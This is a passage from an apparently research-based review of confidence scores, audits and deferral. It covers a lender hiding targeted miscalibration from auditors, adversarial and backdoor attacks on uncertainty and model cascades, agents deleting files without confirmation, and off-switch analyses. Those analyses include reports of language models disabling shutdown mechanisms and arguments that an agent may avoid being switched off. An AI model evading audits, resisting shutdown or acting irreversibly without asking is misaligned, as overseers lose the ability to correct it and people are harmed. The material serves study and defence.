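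The manipulation may also be harder to detect than the overall figures suggest. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can move the calibration error by at most 2 percentage points, but on CIFAR-100 it rose by 11.6 points, so the training must have changed the scores of many images other than willows. A more careful manipulation might avoid this. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can, in principle, build a network that changes the scores in a chosen region without changing any other outputs.

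Miscalibration in a small group can be hard to see even within a single bin. The gap between 60% confidence and 94% accuracy is 34 percentage points, but the Credit bin showed a gap of only 11.4, probably because it also contained applicants about whom the model was genuinely uncertain. If the targeted applicants made up a tenth of their bin and the model were well calibrated on the rest, the gap would be 3.4 points. Checking calibration separately for each group would avoid this problem, but the auditor would have to know which groups to check.

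The lender must also choose how far to lower the scores. The table shows the results on Credit for four target levels. Overlap measures how much the targeted group's scores coincide with everyone else's.

| Intended confidence | Accuracy in the group | Gap in targeted bin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.3% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 60% | 93.7% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 75% | 93.7% | 7.3% | 28% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 4.2% | 49% |

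At 50%, the model is little better than a coin flip for this group. Its low confidence is justified, so it might pass a calibration audit, but checking accuracy by group would expose the change. At 90%, the manipulation is much harder to see, but it would only work if the lender used a very strict threshold, which would also turn away many other applicants.

### What the cryptographic proof adds

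An auditor who only asks the lender for confidence scores has to trust the answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show that in a fairness audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point in approval rates by changing two answers. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the results.

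The lender may have good reasons to keep its model secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In the audit by Rabanser and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The lender commits to a model, which means it publishes a kind of sealed record that it cannot later match to a different model.
2. For each reference case, it proves that the confidence score came from the committed model.
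3. It proves that it sorted the cases into the right bins and added up the totals correctly.
4. It proves whether every bin is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proof prevents the lender from inventing scores, but it doesn't rule out a manipulated model. The lender can still prove that such a model computed the scores, so the audit also needs the calibration test.

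The time and communication needed for the proof depend on the model's size. For Credit, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case on a laptop, or about an hour and 25 gigabytes for the 9,000 reference cases. For the UTKFace model, the estimated time was 333 seconds per image, or about 18 days for 4,741 images.

### Groups missing from the reference data

The audit can measure calibration only where it has reference cases. A random sample of 1,000 Credit cases would include about 22 from the targeted group. If the auditor's source under-represented that group by 90%, the sample would include about two, far too few to reveal a calibration gap. Rabanser and colleagues removed increasing shares of the targeted cases from their reference sets, and detection got worse on every dataset. A faint sign of the manipulation remained even with all of them removed, probably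 because the model had also lost some confidence in similar cases just outside the group.

A hidden trigger is an extreme version of this problem. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) tampered with four language models so that a particular phrase in the prompt raised their uncertainty but left their answers to multiple-choice questions mostly unchanged. The phrase raised uncertainty on 97% to 100% of test questions, counting any increase, however small. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so an ordinary reference set would not reveal the tampering.

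*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a company that knows the audit data before it commits to a model can prepare a model specifically for those data. One such model passed an audit requiring 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published audit schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The attacks targeted accuracy, fairness and privacy, but a lender that saw the reference cases early could presumably fake good calibration as well. The remedy is to use fresh data that are independent of the model and its training data.

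Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failed audit as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident.

### Outsiders who alter the input

Outsiders can alter a model's inputs, even though they usually can't retrain it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes small changes to photographs that lowered image classifiers' confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. One classifier's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7% to 46%. A score with no information would have given about 24%. For another classifier, almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

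They also attacked a classifier with a built-in option to abstain, which answered 78% of cases. Its selective risk, the error rate on the cases it answered, rose from 0.67% to 8.3%. Since its predictions were wrong on 6.5% of all cases, it must have abstained on virtually none of its errors. Before the attack, it had abstained on about 92% of them.

An attacker can do this much damage only by knowing which answers are wrong or having another model that can identify them. Someone who wants a lender to approve more loans doesn't need this information. Combining several classifiers gave some protection, but training a classifier on manipulated images helped little.

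*Calibration Attacks* (2024) later distinguished underconfidence attacks from overconfidence attacks and found both hard to detect because the predicted labels don't change. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that subtle changes to a prompt could also make the confidence that language models express in words misleading, though the answers often changed as well. Common defences were largely ineffective or made the problem worse.

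### Attacks on cascades

A cascade saves money by giving each query to a cheap model first and passing it to a better, more expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is low. A user who wants the better model's answer without paying for it therefore has a reason to lower that confidence.

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, altered images reduced the cheap model's average confidence from 0.87 to 0.04. The cascade sent nearly all queries to the expensive model at most threshold settings, including some meant to defer only a small share of ordinary queries. The attacker didn't need to know the threshold or which confidence score the cascade used.

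The expensive model could still read the altered images, so the attacker got better answers. On the MMBench benchmark, accuracy rose from 74% to 90% with a threshold meant to defer 10% of queries, although this test had only 117 questions. The provider pays for the extra deferrals: if the expensive model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, deferring every query instead of one in ten makes the average query seven times as expensive.

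Liu and colleagues tested three simple defences: compressing the images as JPEG files, adding random noise, and reducing the number of colours. JPEG compression helped most, but none of the three restored normal routing.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked text cascades in both directions. Forcing queries on to the expensive model raised the cost by up to 149%. In one cascade, preventing wrong answers from being passed on cut accuracy from 78% to 21%. Unlike in the attacks on image classifiers, the altered text also made the models' own answers worse. But the expensive model alone would have been right 63% of the time, so most of the loss came from not using it. This attack also lowered the cost by about 10%, so an operator who watched only spending would have seen an improvement.

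Filters that removed suspicious text restored only part of the lost accuracy. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped about 79% of attacks but also interfered with 46% of harmless inputs. Sun and colleagues recommend testing cascades under attack before deployment and monitoring for unusual escalation patterns.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) reports better detection results for routers, which choose a model before any model has answered. Attacks on four routers succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and a trained detector caught almost all of them while flagging fewer than 4% of normal queries. If one query in a thousand were an attack, however, a 4% false alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms for each attack caught. An attacker who knew about the detector could also search for inputs it misses.

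Other work tries to make the scores more robust. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains deferral systems to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) works towards guaranteed limits on how much such changes can worsen calibration.

### Unchecked errors and denied service

A false high score lets an error through without a check, while a false low score takes a case away from a model that could have handled it. False low scores raise costs in a cascade and subject the lender's applicants to hidden discrimination. If human reviewers can't keep up with the extra cases, the service may become unavailable, a danger that *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) identified for systems that can abstain. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven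 Reliability*, calls the deliberate targeting of particular users "covert denial of service".

Abstaining is therefore not always the safe choice, and a higher threshold makes it easier to force a deferral. On Credit, a lender with a threshold of 80% has to push its targets' confidence scores well below 80%. With a threshold of 95%, it could leave them at 90%, where the calibration gap is less than half as large.

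To find falsely high scores, an auditor has to check answers the system accepted, whereas finding falsely low scores requires the answers the model would have given in cases it deferred. Among 100 of the lender's targeted applicants with scores near 60%, about 94 of these withheld predictions would be right, compared with about 60 if the uncertainty were real. But the lender's own records may not allow this check, because nobody finds out whether an applicant who gave up would have repaid the loan.

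## Deferral rules that stop checking where the model is confident

Most deferral systems have the opposite gap in their records from the lender's. When a case goes to a human, the human's decision shows whether the model would have been right. When the system answers by itself, often nobody checks, so the operator learns the truth only about the cases that the rule sends for review. This is called selective feedback. If the rule lets the model answer alone at a confidence level where it is unreliable, the operator gets no evidence of the mistake. This can happen even if nobody manipulates the score and no search or training has optimised it.

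### Five lucky checks

Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error, so the operator should let the model answer only where it is right at least 90% of the time. The operator has to learn the model's accuracy at each confidence level from reviews. At one high confidence level, the model is right only 70% of the time.

A greedy rule acts on the current best estimate, here the share of reviewed answers that were right. Suppose it defers the first five cases at this level and then decides whether to keep deferring. All five answers are right with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In that case the estimate is 100%, so the rule stops deferring at this level and gets no more labels. About 300 of every 1,000 later cases get a wrong answer, but the operator still has only the five right answers on record.

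The risk is higher if the rule keeps updating its estimate after a bad start, because a later run of right answers can raise the estimate to 90% (nine right out of ten, for example). The chance that the rule ever stops checking answers at this confidence level is then about 23%.

Underestimates are corrected as more labels come in. At a level where the model is right 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the first five answers is wrong, in which case the rule keeps deferring. Each deferral brings another label, and the estimate eventually rises above 90%. Overestimates are permanent because the rule stops collecting the labels that would reveal them. The optimizer's curse also favours options whose estimates are too high, but it doesn't involve this loss of data.

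### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to send a random sample of the accepted cases for review anyway. Auditing 5% of them gives about 50 checks per 1,000 cases. At the level in the example, about 35 of the 50 answers would be right, and the standard error of the estimated accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

The estimate would therefore be about 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, which puts it three standard errors below the required 90%. The chance that at least 45 of the 50 answers are right, which would make the level still look acceptable, is less than one in a thousand.

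The audit's fifty reviews count as much as five errors, which is small compared with the error the audit exposes. Trusting the model at this confidence level leads to 300 errors per 1,000 cases, while deferring every case would count as much as 100 errors.

Small shortfalls take much longer to find. If the model is right 88% of the time, estimating its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,060 checks, or 21,000 accepted cases at a 5% audit rate. Such a shortfall also does less harm, causing about 20 extra errors per 1,000 cases. Rare but severe failures are a bigger problem. Being fairly sure of catching even one case from the earlier blind spot takes roughly 3,000 random checks, or 60,000 accepted cases at the same audit rate.

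### Greedy and pessimistic rules in an experiment

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues tested what happens when a system has to learn from selective feedback which confidence levels to trust. They used three small Qwen language models and three question sets, GSM8K and NuminaMath for mathematics and MedMCQA for medicine. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the system took the most common answer. The confidence level was the number of samples that agreed with that answer, which gave 21 levels including one for questions with no usable answer.

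One question arrived per round for 100,000 rounds. The system either gave the model's answer and got no feedback, or put the question in a queue for an expert who was always right. The queue held up to eight questions, and the expert had a 35% chance of answering one in each round. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The researchers measured regret, the extra penalty compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the model's accuracy at every level.

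The greedy rule's results depended heavily on luck. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, its final regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and it deferred between 15% and 31% of questions. Runs that deferred less had more regret, with a correlation between −0.95 and −0.85 in each of the nine combinations of model and question set. An early overestimate had stopped the checks at some levels, as in the example.

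The alternative rule of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, is pessimistic. It replaces the estimated accuracy with a lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If a share p̂ of n reviewed answers was right, the bound is the smallest q for which

n · [p̂ · ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

where T is the total number of rounds. With T = 100,000, five right answers out of five give a lower bound of only 6%, so the rule keeps deferring. The table shows how many reviews it would take for the bound to reach the 90% required in the example.

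| Share of reviewed answers that were right | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 130 |
| 98% | about 270 |
| 95% | about 840 |
| 92% | about 5,900 |

A level with a true accuracy of 70% has almost no chance of passing this test. However, the test also causes many unnecessary reviews at levels that are accurate enough, especially those just above the required accuracy. KL-PBD+, a variant with a smaller safety margin, reduces these unnecessary reviews. On the NuminaMath task, average regret was 1,141 for the greedy rule, 299 for KL-PBD and 115 for KL-PBD+. The variant showed neither the wide spread between runs nor the link between low deferral and high regret. The best greedy run did better than the variant's average, but an operator cannot tell which runs are the lucky ones.

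The advantage of pessimism grows with time. In a separate series of runs on the same task, doubling the number of questions from 100,000 to 200,000 doubled the greedy rule's regret but raised KL-PBD+'s regret by only a fifth. A wrongly trusted level keeps adding regret at the same rate, whereas most of the regret from learning comes early.

Pessimistic rules can also overload the reviewers. Two that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times as much regret as KL-PBD+ in eight of the nine combinations, except for one of the rules on a task where the model was right 95% of the time and seldom needed help. KL-PBD avoids overloading reviewers by requiring less accuracy from the model when the queue is long.

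The experiment drew its questions from a fixed collection, so the accuracy at each level never changed. In practice, accuracy may change because a provider updates the model or users start asking different questions. A pessimistic rule also stops collecting labels at a level once it accepts the model's answers there, so its bound would not reflect such a change. Random audits keep producing new labels, so an operator may need them even with a pessimistic rule.

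### When deferral by confidence is no better than chance

The 70% in the worked example is realistic. On the medical questions, Qwen3-0.6B was right only 68% of the time when all 20 samples agreed, and below full agreement its accuracy hardly varied with the score. If accuracy is the same at every confidence level, deferring the least confident answers catches no more errors than deferring the same number at random. More labels would reveal the problem, but no threshold on the score could fix it.

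A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a more informative confidence score. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested fast decision models on 600 questions from the video game Doom, such as whether to attack an enemy, open a door or collect an item. A rule-based program supplied the right answers. Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model, which was right 69% of the time on its own. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

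| Fast model | Accuracy alone | Ranking score | Accuracy after deferring 30% | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate of the models not trained on the game, but deferring by their confidence was no better than deferring at random. The base version of Laya was less accurate before deferral but reached 75% with it, close to the 76% that a perfect choice of cases to defer would have achieved. Calibration did not identify the best models for deferral either, since the two best-calibrated untrained models had middling ranking scores.

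Some of Laya's advantage came from the fixed order in which the game listed the options. When Bailo shuffled them, Laya's gain over random deferral fell to 7 points. The broader pattern was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the ranking score and the gain over random deferral across nine models and both orders.

Comparing a deferral rule with random deferral also shows how much of an improvement comes from using a better model more often. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model handled household tasks in a text-based simulation and passed its uncertain steps to a larger one. The small model alone completed 68% of the tasks. Deferring uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 81%, but deferring random steps raised it to 77%. The standard deviations were 1 to 3 percentage points, so the uncertainty score's own contribution of about 4 points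 is not very certain.

### When a higher threshold lowers accuracy

Even a score that is informative overall can be misleading in places. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition for a stricter threshold to be safe. Raising the threshold from a to b discards the cases with scores in between. The accuracy before the change is a weighted average:

accuracy above a = w · (accuracy above b) + (1 − w) · (accuracy between a and b)

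where w is the share of the accepted cases that remain. Accuracy therefore falls if the discarded cases were more accurate than those that remain. Suppose 600 cases score between 0.90 and 0.95 and the model is right on 92% of them, while 400 cases score higher and it is right on only 85%. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers accuracy from 89.2% to 85%. Accuracy never falls at any threshold only if there is no such inversion anywhere.

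Doku found a similar failure in predictions of film ratings. The confidence score was based on how many ratings the system already had for the user and the film. For new users, discarding the least confident quarter of predictions steadily reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the system learned from old ratings and predicted later ones, discarding the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but discarding 25% raised it to 1.035. As more predictions were discarded, the error rose as often as it did when they were discarded at random. The number of past ratings indicates where data are scarce, but it can't show whether a user's taste has changed. Using disagreement among five models as the score worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small increase along the way.

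Doku recommends checking for inversions on held-out data before deployment. After deployment, the operator can't run this check without audits, because it requires labels for the accepted cases, which selective feedback doesn't provide.

### Warnings before irreversible steps

Timing also matters when an agent carries out a task over many steps. A doubtful answer can wait for a reviewer, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message by the time its confidence falls. *Designing for Doubt*, a 2026 paper on abstention in autonomous agents, describes how an early irreversible action limits the corrections available at every later step.

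Whether a step needs review depends on how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. If a misdirected email is 50 times as bad as having to do a review, sending the email without review is better only when confidence is above 98%. If opening the wrong file is less bad than having to do a review, reviewing that step is never worthwhile, whatever the confidence. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two actions.

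Agents don't reliably pause by themselves. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions changed from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder, and Gemini 3 Flash deleted the files without asking for confirmation. In another test, only a lack of funds prevented a transfer of $5 million.

Waiting for a clearer warning may not help, because confidence becomes informative only late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to state their confidence after every step of long research tasks. At the final step, a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one 85% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tracked exceeded 60%, and after 90% of the run all were still below 70%. One reason is that agents often switch to a new line of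 search, so their earlier confidence referred to a plan they had since abandoned. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch. *Last Step Matters* recommends using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better than intervening during the run. That suits research tasks, where the agent only searches and reads, but restarting can't undo actions such as sending an email.

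Help can quickly become less useful as a run goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. On one benchmark, agents that never received missing information about the goal solved 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts. This rose to 78% when they received the information after 10% of the run, and to 50% when they received it after 30%. After 70%, it no longer helped. Missing input data remained useful for longer, until about the middle of the run.

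When three models could decide for themselves when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came too late to help when the goal was unclear. A rule that triggers questions only when confidence is low might do no better, because confidence is not very informative halfway through a run, although the two studies used different tasks.

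### Predicting failure and preventing it

Even an accurate early warning may not improve the outcome. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. On held-out tasks, it assigned a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

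On questions that require combining several facts, these interventions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. Another agent, GLM-4.7, at best stayed at 70%. The interventions rescued some failing runs but derailed others that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts, then

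change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B had r = 12% and d = 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised the success rate by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment, but its estimate of d is rough because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks per run.

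A failure predictor may detect hard tasks rather than runs that have gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates the two. Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator decide whether to attempt it or which model to use, but not when to interrupt a run. Bailo found something similar in Doom, where Laya's confidence separated the kinds of situation Laya handled well from those it handled badly, but was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers within a given kind.

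The most detailed evidence comes from *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026). They tested four methods of intervening at every step before the last in 1,864 runs by two agents. After each intervention they let the agent continue to the end, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On one benchmark, uncertainty separated failed runs from successful ones up to 73% of the time. It was little help in choosing where to intervene. Within a failed run, the typical rank correlation between a step's uncertainty and the benefit of intervening there was at most 0.15 for the method they studied most closely. Intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score with all four methods.

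They then trained a monitor on the measured benefits instead of on failures, and set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it would interrupt. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Its training data came from replaying each run up to each step and trying something different from there, which is possible in a simulator but not with real payments or emails.

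## Agents that defer because they are unsure of their objective

In the systems described so far, an operator decides when the system has to defer. Some alignment researchers want to build agents that have their own reason to defer. Such an agent's objective is to give people what they want, but it starts out unsure what that is. A person's attempt to stop it is evidence that its plan is bad, so stopping serves its objective. Whether the agent acts or defers then depends on its confidence that its plan is good, and the proposal is only as reliable as that confidence.

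### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan that is worth u to the human. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, which is worth E[u].
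- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by proposing the plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

A rational human allows the plan if u is at least 0, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, deferring is at least as good as the other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Unlike the agents that inflate their confidence to win approval, this robot gains nothing from approval itself.

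Suppose u is +1 with probability p and −2 otherwise. Acting is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and deferring is worth p.

| Robot's belief p that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The gain from asking is positive while the robot has any doubt, but it gets very small as p approaches 1. When p is above two thirds, the gain is 2(1 − p). With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the robot stops asking once p exceeds 0.975.

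This happens whether or not the belief is right. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that a plan is good, but plans of that kind are good only 70% of the time. Acting is worth 0.10 on average and asking is worth 0.65, but the robot acts. Like the greedy deferral rule, it stops getting the answers that could correct its belief. A robot that picks the most promising of many plans is especially likely to be overconfident about its choice, because of the optimizer's curse.

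Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But an extremely unsure agent can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more plans to choose from.

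### Human errors and missing information

The robot also has less reason to defer if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, regardless of the plan's value. Even if asking is free, a robot with p above two thirds defers only if ε is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p). This limit is 33% for a robot that is 80% sure of its plan, 9.5% for one that is 95% sure, and 2% for one that is 99% sure.

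Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about u is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here π(u) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth u, and π′ is its slope. The human makes a correction by overruling the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human's choice depends strongly on the plan's value. The second is the value that would be lost if corrections were random. The paper's example where the second term should be larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

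*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the irrational human in the 2017 paper tries to minimise her own utility, and instead assume a human who is rational within cognitive limits. They prove that a robot will remain under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her preferences, which rules out models that give only a single best estimate.

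Even a small chance of miscommunication can remove an agent's incentive to defer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that might book a hotel for its user. It believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the user would refuse a booking with negative value. If the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability ε, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Booking without asking is then better if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

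Neth also points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that might update wrongly can sometimes do better by refusing free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes do better by refusing it too, because new evidence might mislead it.

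In all these cases, the human at least knows what the plan is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. The AI has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

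| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 is running | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 is running | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should say yes only when version 2.0 is running, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So bypassing a perfectly rational human can be optimal even when both want the same thing. Always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the AI knows. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human somewhat more information, or the AI somewhat less, can make the AI defer less often.

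### Errors in the agent's assumptions

People want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks whether a robot still has an incentive to defer in such cases, using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. A safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's code contains a sign error, and the robot calculates the two possible values of the risky plan as 2 and 54.

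The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preference, as the proposal requires, but it thinks the risky plan is better whatever that preference is, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the plan is worth −50, which gives the human an average loss of 2.5. That is more than the most the human could gain, so the human loses on average by using the robot.

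Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a robot that assigns zero probability to u = −2 gains nothing by asking, and even the slightest penalty for asking would make it stop asking.

Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders helps in Carey's example. The human can order the safe plan and press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the switch, it does so, and the expected value is negative again. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

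Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown orders absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one. They acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from data on human preferences. They cite an experiment in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

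### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more basic objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. If an agent defers only because people know something it doesn't, it can learn what they know and then act without them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

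In the essay's example, an agent thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If it guesses, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. Suppose it expects people to achieve 70% if it lets them switch it off and take over. Shutting down is then better than guessing. But if the agent stays on and finds out which one people want before acting, it expects to achieve 100% minus whatever is lost while learning. If that loss is less than 30 percentage points, the agent does best to avoid being switched off.

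This would be harmless if the agent ended up with the right answer. But in the example, people want neither paperclips nor staples, and no evidence can lead the agent to an objective it never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for the off-switch result, along with calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently rational human decisions.

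Russell replied that an agent should start with a broad prior and never become certain of something false, so the paperclip example works only because the designer ruled out everything people want. He also argued that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get 99.9% of the possible benefit. He added that waiting and observing is also an action, and the agent would ask permission for it unless it was sure that people would agree.

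Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it expects further evidence not to be worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. The agent can foresee this and protect itself from shutdown in the meantime. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from human values. An agent with a perfect rule still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, although nobody would need to.

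The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% figure doesn't settle this, because he measures the difference between objectives by what happens when the agent maximises the wrong one. A designer can usually compare objectives only on ordinary cases, and two objectives that agree on 99.9% of those cases may still have very different best outcomes. Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is a prediction, and the exchange contains no proof of it.

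### Knowing that a proxy is wrong

An agent that has learned all it can may still be uncertain about its objective, but the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has shown that this uncertainty may not affect what it does. Let V be an option's value according to the proxy and W the error, so that the option's true value is V + W. If any pattern of errors across the options is exactly as likely as the same pattern with every sign reversed, the average error is zero for every option. The expected true value is then V, and the agent chooses as if it trusted the proxy completely.

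Suppose a risky plan has a proxy value of 10 and an equally likely error of +20 or −20, while a modest plan has a proxy value of 8 and an equally likely error of +1 or −1. The agent picks the risky plan because its expected value is higher, even though it has a 50% chance of being worth −10. If the agent can ask someone who knows the true value and will reject the plan when that value is negative, proposing the risky plan is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. Symmetric uncertainty therefore makes asking more valuable, but it doesn't make the agent more cautious when nobody can answer.

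Knowing how the proxy tends to fail does help. Armstrong considers an agent that knows only that maximising the proxy does worse than some default policy. Suppose the default is worth 5, and the policy with the highest proxy value scores 10 but is really worth either 18 or 2. If the agent considered both equally likely, the policy's expected value would be 10, and the agent would choose it. But the agent knows that this policy is worse than the default, which rules out 18. The policy must therefore be worth 2, so the agent keeps to the default.

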